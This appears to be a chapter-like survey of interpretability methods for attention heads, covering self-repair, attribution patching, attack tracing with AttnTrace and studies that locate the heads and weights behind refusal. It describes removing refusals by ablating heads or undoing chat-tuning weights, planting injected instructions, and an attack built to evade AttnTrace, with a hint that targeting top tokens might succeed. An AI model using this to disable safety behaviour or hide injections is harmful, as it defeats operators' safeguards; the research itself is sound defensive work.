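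*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a head in GPT-2 small that looks more like a backup. Its direct contribution to the right name rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the researchers removed the heads that normally supply the name. With only two measurements, we can't tell whether the contribution rose abruptly or linearly. Even before the removal, the head gave the right name 0.29 of its attention. Across all heads, attention to the right name separated known backup heads from others with an AUROC of 0.96. Attention weights can therefore reveal a head's potential role when ablating that head alone would show little, at least in a small model where researchers already know what a backup head should attend to.

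Self-repair may also weaken as models grow. Gupta and colleagues removed similar contributions from six models in the Pythia family, all trained on the same data. They then repeated the test while holding the main backup heads and the copy-suppression heads at their original outputs. The table gives the results in logits for the two smallest and two largest models, where a negative loss is an improvement.

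| Parameters | Contribution removed | Loss in output | Loss with the responses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, ablation would have made the heads look useless or slightly harmful. In the largest, about two thirds of the removed contribution showed up as a loss, although preventing the responses still made the loss much larger. Gupta and colleagues report a similar trend in a second family, OPT. If this trend continued, ablation would be more informative in larger models. But they tested only one task, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's best models.

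The right measure depends on the purpose. An operator who plans to delete a head needs to measure the loss with self-repair active, because the deployed model will compensate in the same way. To find out whether the head helped produce the original answer, a researcher needs to measure its contribution with that compensation prevented.

### Four rungs of evidence

Even a head that is clearly necessary may not do what its discoverers think it does. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (June 2026), Philip Quirke distinguishes four rungs of evidence for claims about a head's role:

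1. Necessity: removing the head damages the behaviour.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's output.
3. Same-prompt repair: after removal, restoring the head's original output repairs the damage.
4. Cross-prompt transfer: moving the head's output into a different prompt makes the model carry out the computation that the first prompt requested.

Quirke tested attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using short prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. He zeroed heads to find small sets that mattered more for one kind of task than for the others. Classifiers identified the kind of task from the selected heads' outputs with accuracies between 0.76 and 0.93.

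Clock times in Qwen looked like a promising case. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. On every other kind of task, removing them lowered it by at most 0.486. Restoring the leading head's original output at the prompt's positions repaired 0.82 of the damage from removing that head, while restoring it at the answer's positions repaired only 0.06. The head therefore mattered while the model processed the question. A researcher might conclude that it signals whether to add or subtract.

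Quirke then moved the head's state from a prompt with an instruction to add into a matching prompt with an instruction to subtract. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but a control state, from a prompt for the same computation as the target, raised it by 1.338. Other candidate answers also became more likely. The patch had therefore moved the prompt's broad context rather than the instruction to add.

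Other heads repaired the damage almost completely and transferred even less. The table shows how much the log-probability of the first prompt's answer changed after the transfer.

| Model and task | Heads tested | Damage repaired at the prompt | Change after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 1 | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 1 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 1 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
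| Mistral, dates | 1 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | 5 | 0.98 | −0.006 |

These results show that the first three rungs don't imply the fourth, but they don't rule out a portable state that selects the computation. Quirke ran the full transfer test with matched controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, used 25 prompts for each kind of task, and did not test feed-forward blocks. The earlier transfer results also lack complete confidence intervals. The Qwen head is in the model's first layer, where attention has not yet combined information from different tokens, so it was perhaps never a likely place for a decision about the whole prompt.

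The most serious gap is the lack of a positive control, a case where the same test finds a state that is known to exist. Quirke had two partial ones. Adding a known task vector to the residual stream in Qwen raised success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly requested something else. In one of three training runs of a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention overrode the requested operation 94% of the time, against 33% for a random control. The other two runs did not form a suitable state to test. Neither control moves an attention head's state against an explicit instruction in a large model. A failed transfer could therefore mean that the state isn't there or that the method can't move it.

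Most safety interventions don't need all four rungs. Removing a head to stop a behaviour requires evidence that the head is necessary for that behaviour and that removing it does little other damage. The claim that a head makes the decision to refuse, or that its state can trigger refusal in any conversation, requires evidence of cross-prompt transfer, with controls as strict as Quirke's.

### Fitting gates for all heads at once

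Patching requires matched prompts and a hypothesis about what differs between them, which is hard to arrange for long mathematical solutions. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoid this by multiplying each head's output by a gate G between 0 and 1 and fitting all the gates together. The model itself stays fixed. The fit minimises

$$-\sum \log P(\text{correct text} \mid \text{prompt}, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum \sigma^{-1}(G)$$

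The first term rewards good predictions. Because σ⁻¹ increases with G, the second pushes gates towards 1 if λ is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. Here λ is a training weight, not a dose. Nam and colleagues fit the gates once with each sign. In both fits, the gate stays near 1 for a head that helps the task and near 0 for a head that interferes. If a head makes no difference, the second term determines its gate, which ends near 1 when λ is positive and near 0 when it is negative.

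The study applied the method to four Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. As predicted, performance fell when the helpful heads were switched off, hardly changed without the irrelevant ones and improved without the interfering ones. Heads that mediation analysis had identified also tended to get high scores for helpfulness. However, the switching test started from the fitted gates, not from the intact model, so it confirms the heads' roles only within the set that the fit had selected.

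Those roles often changed when Nam and colleagues repeated the fit from ten random starting points. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 68.5% of heads counted as helpful for a set of language tasks in at least one fit, but only 1.4% did in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. A safety intervention that removes the set found by one fit may therefore leave another set intact that can still produce the behaviour.

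The method can also search for heads that matter for one ability but not another. Nam and colleagues fitted gates to stop a model from inferring tasks from worked examples while keeping its ability to follow written instructions, and the reverse. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When they tried to remove only instruction following, accuracy on forming plurals fell from 98% to 0% with instructions and only to 92% with examples. In the reverse experiment, accuracy with examples fell to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. The ability they meant to keep held up on three of the six tasks in one direction and four in the other. Removing heads can therefore spare an ability on the tasks used to choose them but damage it on other tasks.

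### How much the scores vary

A head's average effect may also hide large differences between prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) call the causal effect of a component "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property". They calculated exact mediation scores for each connection between components in GPT-2 small, one input at a time, and found that the standard deviation of a connection's score across inputs was often close to half its mean.

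The scores vary because the inputs differ, not because the measurements are unreliable. For a fixed pair of prompts, the exact score is the same every time. The average is also easy to estimate. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 independent inputs give a standard error of 5% of the mean. But because the scores vary, we can't assume that the average holds for each prompt.

The variation is a bigger problem when researchers use the scores to select a circuit, a small set of connections they consider responsible for a behaviour. Méloux and colleagues repeated the selection on 100 randomly resampled versions of each dataset, using fast approximations to patching, which vary more than exact scores. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal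 size would share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 0.8, which would mean sharing about 89%.

The exact scores cover only GPT-2 small and two simple tasks, so the amount of variation in a current model could be quite different. But variation matters for any safety measure that has to work on every prompt. If a head's effect on refusal averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the effects followed a normal distribution, the head would have the opposite effect on about 2% of prompts, and an attacker would only need to find some of those.

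## Estimating influence with gradients and other attribution methods

Researchers need to patch every head on many prompts because a head's effect can vary greatly between them. Exact activation patching takes a separate run of the model for each component and each pair of prompts, so testing the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.3-70B on 100 pairs would take 512,000 runs. Testing every component this way is impractical for smaller components such as neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to patch for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers therefore estimate most effects and patch only the components that look important.

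### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces the exact effect of a patch with a first-order estimate:

$$\text{effect} \approx (n' - n)^\top\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

Here n is the component's value on the original prompt, n′ is its value on the second prompt, and L is the measure of behaviour, such as the log-probability of the right answer. The gradient ∂L/∂n is the rate at which L changes with each entry of n. If a head's output changes from (1, 2) to (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimated change in L is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 1.2. Two forward runs give n and n′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, so each pair of prompts needs three runs however many components the model has.

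The estimate assumes that L changes at a constant rate from n to n′. Kramár and colleagues found two common situations where this assumption causes the estimate to miss an important component. They worry less about overrating an unimportant one, because researchers will discover that error when they patch the top-ranked components. They won't discover a missed component this way, because they don't patch those ranked near the bottom.

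### Saturated attention

The first situation arises in the softmax. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and s is the first token's score minus the second's. The first token's weight is then w = 1/(1 + e^−s), and its gradient with respect to s is w(1 − w). The table compares the true change in w with the first-order estimate for four changes in s.

| s before | s after | Weight before | Weight after | True change | Estimated change |
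|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.38 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.98 | 0.12 | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| 8 | −2 | 0.9997 | 0.12 | −0.88 | −0.003 |
| 0 | −10 | 0.50 | 0.00005 | −0.50 | −2.50 |

In the third row, the estimate is about 260 times too small. The head attends almost entirely to the first token, so a slight change in the score has almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even though a large change would redirect the head. The estimate is therefore least reliable where an attention plot shows nearly all the weight on one token. In the last row, the estimate is too large, with a predicted drop of 2.5 in a weight that started at 0.5 and cannot fall below zero.

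Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax. To estimate the effect of changing a query, it combines the query from the second prompt with the original keys, which gives the new attention weights A′ exactly. It uses the gradient only for what happens after that:

$$\text{effect} \approx (A' - A)^\top\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}$$

In the third row, this gives the correct change of −0.88 in the weight. A changed key affects every position that attends to it, so the method sums the estimates for each key over those positions. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward runs. In a test on Pythia-12B, the two prompts asked which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. Many of the components that the plain estimate missed were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot, and the correction found most of them.

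Integrated gradients, an older method, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient at many points between the two values. With enough points, it also gives −0.88 in the third row, but each point needs its own backward pass.

### Effects that cancel

The second situation is when a component has opposing effects. Suppose a head directly adds 1.0 to the measure of behaviour, and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.8, so the head's true total effect is 0.2. If the gradient overstates the later layer's response by a quarter, the estimate is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, so a moderate error in one part makes the head look irrelevant.

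AtP* reduces this risk by computing the estimates once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging their absolute values. If the whole response in the example passes through one layer of a 36-layer model, the estimate is 1.0 when that layer's gradient is zeroed and 0 when any other layer's is. AtP* divides the sum by the number of layers minus one, here 35, which gives about 0.03. This is still well below the true 0.2, but high enough to rank the head above components that do nothing.

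Effects can also cancel between prompts. If a head has an effect of +0.4 on half the prompts and −0.4 on the other half, its average effect is zero, but attribution patching gives it a score of 0.4 because it averages absolute values. For safety work, this score is arguably better than the average that Kramár and colleagues treat as the true effect, because an attacker can choose the prompts.

Across Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with far fewer runs than patching components singly or in groups. AtP* usually improved on it and missed only a small minority of components. However, the tests covered few prompts, often a single pair, and checked only the ranking of the estimated effects, not their size. They also used patching results as the ground truth, so a component could rank low because self-repair had hidden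 its contribution.

### Attribution graphs and fixed attention

Another way to deal with the softmax is to leave it out of the calculation. When a prompt changes, a head's output changes partly because the value vectors are different and partly because the weights are:

$$\sum_j \alpha'_j v'_j - \sum_j \alpha_j v_j = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(v'_j - v_j) + \sum_j (\alpha'_j - \alpha_j)\,v'_j$$

A method that holds attention fixed keeps the first sum and drops the second. Jain and Wallace did this with their gradients in 2019, and Anthropic does it in its attribution graphs. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced a model's feed-forward blocks with a trained substitute made of features, which are units that often respond to a recognisable concept. They froze the attention weights and the normalisation at their values for each prompt. This makes the direct effect of one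 feature on another linear, and a graph can show these effects as arrows leading from the words of the prompt to the answer.

The graphs show what information a head moved, but not why it attended where it did. In one example, a text mentioned Aunt Sally and later broke off after "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continued it with "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which explains almost nothing. When the model correctly chose option B in a question about the year World War II ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but did not show how the model knew that B was right. Ameisen and colleagues admit that this makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. An injected instruction would pose the same problem, since the graph could show that the instruction contributed to the answer but not why the model attended to it over the user's request.

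Where attention isn't central, interventions give the graphs some support. A graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. But when the researchers disturbed the substitute and the original model in the same way, the results were similar one layer later and increasingly different after that. In a graph of Haiku refusing a scrambled request for malware, the substitute's errors hid almost everything between the request and the refusal.

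Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap. If the query and the key are each a sum of features, the attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a,b} q_a^\top k_b$$

Here q_a is what feature a adds to the query and k_b is what feature b adds to the key. The remaining terms account for biases and errors. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph, so they knew which heads' scores to examine. In the Aunt Sally example, these heads' queries matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to an option with a feature for correct answers.

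Interventions confirmed both accounts. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts. When they suppressed the correct-answer feature on option B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed. In the first experiment, they had to edit 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits.

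The method still explains attention scores, not attention weights. In a head that chooses between two tokens, a score of 5 gives a weight of 0.99 if the other token scores 0, but only 0.27 if it scores 6. A full explanation therefore has to include tokens that received little attention, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Several heads may also share one function, a problem called attention superposition. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report experiments on this problem in *Progress on Attention*, but call them preliminary. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced an interactive tool for investigating heads.

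### Tracing an output back to injected text

After an attack, an operator may care more about which text caused the bad output than about which heads were involved. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights to find that text. The method divides the context into short texts, runs a model over the prompt and output together, and averages the attention from the output to each token over all heads and layers. It then makes two changes to this measure.

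The first is to score each text by its five most-attended tokens instead of all of them. Attention concentrates on a few tokens, such as full stops, which seem to gather information from the whole sentence, so including the rest mostly adds noise. The second change deals with attackers who plant several texts that compete for attention. Suppose one injected token has a score of 5 and 100 ordinary tokens have a score of 0. The injected token gets a weight of 0.60. If the attacker adds four more like it, each gets only 0.18, although each is as dangerous as before. Wang and colleagues therefore draw 30 random selections, each containing 40% of the texts, and average a text's scores over them:

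$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{b\,:\,t \text{ in selection } b} e_b(t)$$

Here e_b(t) is the top-five average for text t in selection b. The formula divides by 30 even though a text appears in only about 12 selections. By chance, one text may appear 15 times and another 9 times, which gives the first a score two thirds higher for the same attention. Dividing by each text's number of appearances would remove this noise.

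The table compares AttnTrace with simple average attention and with methods that remove texts and measure the change in the output's probability. Each method selects five texts, and precision is the share of these that the attacker planted. The model is Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Injected instructions (MuSiQue): precision | Seconds | False documents (HotpotQA): precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
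| Average attention | 0.77 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Each text on its own | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Leave one text out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| TracLLM (combines several of these methods) | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

AttnTrace was clearly better at finding false documents. For injected instructions, giving the model each text on its own worked nearly as well and took a fifth of the time. Leaving out one text worked badly because the attacker had planted five texts, so four remained when one was removed.

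Removing the texts that AttnTrace identifies tests whether they caused the output. In an experiment with three copies of an injected instruction, the attack succeeded 77% of the time before Wang and colleagues removed the five texts AttnTrace had identified, and 1% of the time afterwards. The method even worked for GPT-5, whose attention weights are not public. Wang and colleagues ran Llama over GPT-5's output and used Llama's attention weights instead, and removing the identified texts cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. Llama's weights can't show what happened inside GPT-5, but they helped locate text closely related to the output, and removing that text showed that it had caused the output.

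AttnTrace can also help detectors find attacks in long texts. When Attention Tracker checked only the three texts that AttnTrace ranked highest, instead of the whole context, its AUROC on a basic attack rose from 0.70 to 0.95.

The method does worse when an attacker splits an instruction into four fragments that the model has to combine. When the method flagged five texts, it found 77% to 87% of the fragments, depending on the dataset. When it flagged ten, it found 88% to 98%, but more than half of the flagged texts were harmless. The method flags a fixed number of texts whether or not there was an attack, so the operator needs some other sign that the output is wrong. It usually takes 10 to 20 seconds, which is fine for an investigation but too slow to protect a working agent, unless the operator runs the selections in parallel.

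Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat AttnTrace by optimising malicious text to draw little attention, but AttnTrace found the text every time. They made the attack easier by using the weights of only one layer. However, the attack reduced the average attention over all tokens of the malicious text, while AttnTrace uses only the five tokens that receive the most attention. Targeting those five tokens might work better.

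### Learning a ranking from interventions

Components inside the model are harder to check than injected text, because nobody planted them and the right answer is unknown. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, avoid estimating effects and train the ranking on interventions directly. Each component has a score s. At each training step, the method draws a random budget k and gives each component a mask:

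$$\text{mask} = \sigma(s + c_k)$$

The constant c_k makes the masks add up to the budget, k. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the masks are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for a budget of one, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for a budget of two. A component with a mask of 0.71 keeps 71% of its own value and takes the other 29% from its value on a second prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original behaviour at every budget. This produces a single ranking of components, which a researcher can use to choose a set of any size.

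This approach leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the rest, and measures how much of the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits survives. Its average score on connections between components was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But a ranking that reproduced the model's behaviour perfectly, however many components were kept, would score about 1. The selected parts therefore greatly exaggerate the behaviour, presumably because the ranking leaves out components that oppose it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and add another, which checks whether the right answer still has the higher logit and gives more weight to small sets of components. On that measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

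The weaker gradient methods agreed with the learned ranking on attention heads but not on feed-forward blocks. Estimates that take little compute may therefore be good enough to rank heads, at least on the benchmark's short and fairly simple tasks.

Arora and colleagues also learned a ranking of the weight changes that had turned a base model into a chat model. They used it to select about 1% of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and undoing the changes to those weights removed most refusals with little loss of ability. The score on a test of instruction following fell from 74.7 to 71.7. When a gradient method selected the same number of weights, fewer refusals disappeared and the score fell to 47.5.

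### From a ranking to a change in refusal

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested how well different methods rank the rows of weights in attention and feed-forward matrices. Each row produces one entry of a matrix's output. In five base models, they zeroed the rows that a method ranked lowest, which should do little damage, and separately the rows it ranked highest. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of the rows zeroed. It also shows how similar each method's ranking from 8 texts was to its ranking from 128.

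| Ranking method | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity without lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without highest-ranked rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size × input size (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8.32 million |
| Last two combined | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |

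Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. The two most stable rankings were by far the worst at finding rows that the model did not need. Stability is therefore no evidence that a ranking is correct, although an unstable result, such as the circuits that Méloux and colleagues resampled, is still a reason for caution.

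Even the best ranking left a badly damaged model, with an average accuracy of 0.392 on eight tasks. The poor rankings left models with about 0.28, roughly the level of guessing. Eswar and colleagues summarise each method by subtracting the third column from the fourth, but the difference is not very informative, because a model with a perplexity of one million is as useless as one with a perplexity of eight million.

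They then used the rankings to make four chat models refuse more harmful requests. They estimated how much each row favoured openings such as "Sure" over openings such as "Unfortunately", and compared the estimates for harmful prompts with those for similar harmless ones. They zeroed rows that promoted compliance mainly on the harmful prompts, but spared rows that mattered for language in general. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused after edits based on relevance propagation.

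| Type of request | Selected rows | Random rows in the same layers (average of three) |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.814 | 0.274 |
| Crime | 0.926 | 0.264 |
| Adult content | 0.498 | 0.043 |
| Medical | 0.768 | 0.003 |
| Legal | 0.560 | 0.005 |

This is strong evidence that the method found the right rows and not just the right layers. Eswar and colleagues picked the best of 36 settings for each real edit but made no such selection for the random rows. That favours the real edits, but it can hardly explain gaps this large. Ranking by average activation was harmful, lowering refusals of hateful requests from 0.488 to 0.124.

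The edits caused too many side effects to deploy, as Eswar and colleagues agree. Refusals of the matched harmless prompts stayed at or below 8% for the hate and crime edits. But on a harder set of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by 22 to 34 percentage points for the hate and crime edits, and to about zero for most of the medical and legal ones. A test that used only the matched harmless prompts would have missed the rise in refusals.

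Only about 15% of the top 1% of rows were in attention and the rest were in the feed-forward blocks, so a search limited to attention heads might miss most of what controls this behaviour. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients also ranked largely different rows highest, and only 3% to 6% of the rows in either top 1% were in both. Both sets produced refusals, so each is sufficient, but the experiment doesn't show that either is necessary.

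### Checking a score before a safety edit

Before relying on an attribution score, an operator should test it in four steps:

1. Make the planned edit and measure the behaviour on prompts that played no part in the ranking.
2. Make the same edit to random components of the same type and number in the same layers, and credit the ranking only with the difference.
3. Patch random groups of the components that the score ranked low.
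4. Measure the model's general abilities and its answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

In the third step, Kramár and colleagues look for components that the score missed. They compare groups that contain a given component with groups that don't, and calculate an upper limit on the effect of any component missed by the ranking. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up. This assumption can fail badly, as it did for the neurons in GPT-2 small.

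After an edit meant to remove a harmful behaviour, other components may still be able to produce it. The operator should therefore also rerun the attribution on the edited model, preferably with a second method, and attack the model with prompts optimised to bring the behaviour back.

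## Finding the attention heads behind refusal

Eswar and colleagues raised refusals by removing rows of weights, most of them outside attention. Other safety researchers hope to find a few attention heads that make a model refuse harmful requests. If such heads exist, developers could monitor and protect them, but damage to those few heads could disable refusal. Results differ on how few heads are enough and where they are, largely because researchers use different methods to choose heads, remove them and recognise refusals.

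### Ships: scoring a head by its effect

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, made the best-known case that a single head can matter. Their Safety Head Important Score, or Ships, compares a model's predictions for a harmful query with and without one head:

$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\ \|\ p(q;\theta \setminus h)\big)$$

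Here q is the query, θ the full model, θ \ h the model without head h, and p the predicted probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero if the two models' predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

Ships measures how much removing a head changes the model's output probabilities, but not whether the model becomes more likely to comply. Suppose a model begins a refusal with a probability of 0.90, a compliant answer with 0.05 and nonsense with 0.05. Removing one head changes these to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, and removing another changes them to 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. Both heads score 0.86, but only the first removal makes the model likely to comply. Zhou and colleagues assume that any shift away from refusal is a shift towards compliance, so researchers need to check the score against the model's written answers.

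Zhou and colleagues checked this by removing the top-scoring head for each query. The share of harmful queries that the model answered rose from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna-7B, another model built on Llama 2. Because the head could differ between queries, these results don't show that one head controls refusal in general. A second version of Ships therefore scores each head over a whole set of harmful queries, by how far removing it rotates the main directions of the final residual stream. A search called Sahara then builds a group of heads by adding the highest-scoring head at each step. A single head chosen this way raised the share by 0.63 on one set of queries and 0.58 on another. As a control, they removed each of Llama 2's 1,024 heads in turn, and most removals had a negligible effect.

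The size of the effect depended on how Zhou and colleagues removed a head. They either flattened its attention, so that the head attended equally to every permitted position, or shrank its output to almost nothing. The table gives the increase in the share of harmful queries answered, averaged over groups of one to five heads.

| Model and queries | Flattened attention | Output near zero |
|---|---|---|
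| Llama 2, Malicious Instruct | +0.68 | +0.02 |
| Llama 2, JailbreakBench | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna, Malicious Instruct | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Vicuna, JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.08 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads matter because they extract crucial information from the request. The Llama 2 results fit this explanation, but flattening had no advantage in Vicuna on Malicious Instruct. In Llama 2, the ten highest-scoring heads under one type of removal hardly overlapped with the ten under the other, so the two columns probably differ in which heads were removed as well as how.

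The tests counted any answer containing certain keywords as a refusal, even if the answer was harmful. The keywords included common words such as "However" and "In fact". An irrelevant answer without any keyword could count as harmful, so the tests treated very short or repetitive answers as harmless to reduce this error. Most of the tests also left out the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. With Llama 2's official format and a system prompt, removal still raised the share of harmful answers from 0 to more than 0.3, but the effect was smaller.

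Another experiment suggests that the name "safety head" may be misleading. Zhou and colleagues replaced the chat model's attention parameters with those of the base model, which had not yet had safety training, and the modified model was almost as safe as the original chat model. The heads that matter for refusal may therefore still do what they did before safety training, such as picking out the topic of a request. Safety training may mainly have trained other parts of the model to act on that information.

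### Ranking heads by a refusal direction

Another way to find heads is to look at what they write into the residual stream. Earlier work by Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the stream, calculated as the average state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, score each head by how much it writes along this direction at the prompt's last token:

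$$s_h = \frac{|o_h \cdot r|}{\|r\|}$$

Here o is the head's output and r is the refusal direction. The absolute value is an odd choice, because a head whose output points strongly against r scores as high as one whose output points equally strongly along r.

Huang and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each of 50 harmful prompts and masked the outputs of the highest-ranked heads. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge the answers of four chat models. Masking a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common. In one example, Llama 3 refused a request but answered it after 50 heads, about 5% of the total, were masked. Masking around 200 heads made the answers incoherent or very short. The paper reports no comparison with random heads, which matters more for 50 heads than for one because masking any 50 might disturb a model's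 behaviour.

A low rate of harmful answers doesn't always mean that a model is refusing. As Huang and colleagues removed more attention heads from Qwen, it replied more often that it wasn't sure what the user meant. These replies made up none of its answers with 50 heads removed, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. They contain no harmful information, but they resulted from confusion about the request and shouldn't be counted as refusals.

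In three models tested in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), removing the five heads most aligned with a shared refusal direction reduced the component of the model's state along that direction more than removing random heads did. Copying the same heads' outputs into control prompts increased that component. However, this evidence is partly circular, because the paper used the same direction to select the heads and to measure the outcome.

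Some heads appear to work against refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, studied models that reason in writing before they answer. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict refusal from the model's internal state. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. To find the cause, they gave the probe each head's output on its own:

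$$s_{i,h} = W^\top \Delta h_{i,h} + b$$

W and b are the probe's parameters, and Δh is what head h in layer i adds to the residual stream at the drop. The heads that lower the score most are called refusal suppression heads. The score covers only what a head adds directly. It also assumes that a probe trained on the last layer applies to the outputs of earlier layers.

Yin and colleagues set the outputs of 3% of heads to zero, which brought the rate of harmful answers below 10% on two sets of harmful requests, as judged by LlamaGuard-4. Two of the models they studied started with rates between 19% and 38%. This result is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper reports neither a comparison with random heads nor a test of general abilities after the removal, and a model that writes nonsense would also produce few harmful answers. Yin and colleagues limited how many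 heads they removed because removing many can make the text collapse. They also warn that the edit could damage other abilities and that self-repair may limit its effect.

### How much of refusal lies in heads

Studies that examine only attention heads can't show how much refusal depends on the rest of the model. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searched heads and neurons together. It gave each unit a mask of 0 or 1 and used gradients to find a set of units whose removal stops refusal, with a penalty to keep the set small. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-Guard-3-8B judged whether answers were harmful. MMLU tests general knowledge, and AgentHarm is a set of harmful tasks not used in the search.

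| Units removed | Harmful answers, familiar type of request | Harmful answers, AgentHarm | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 7.9% | 69.7 |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2 |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.3 |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | 64.2 |

When the search covered only heads, it removed more heads, did more damage to the model's knowledge and affected refusal less. Whole heads are therefore a poor unit for describing refusal in this model. Refusal could still lie within attention, because SafeSeek's definition of a neuron includes single entries in the outputs of attention matrices, so the neurons in the last row may include parts of heads.

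Yu and colleagues also claim that the circuit is sufficient, because the model gave no harmful answers when they kept only 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons. But a model that has lost about 99% of its units could hardly give a useful answer to anything. A convincing test would check that the remaining circuit refuses harmful requests in coherent text and doesn't refuse harmless ones. This set of units also differs in size from the set whose removal stopped refusal, so the two aren't the same, although the paper treats them as one safety circuit.

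Feed-forward blocks may also contribute to refusal, so *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) tests them alongside attention heads and allows for refusal circuits in which feed-forward blocks matter most.

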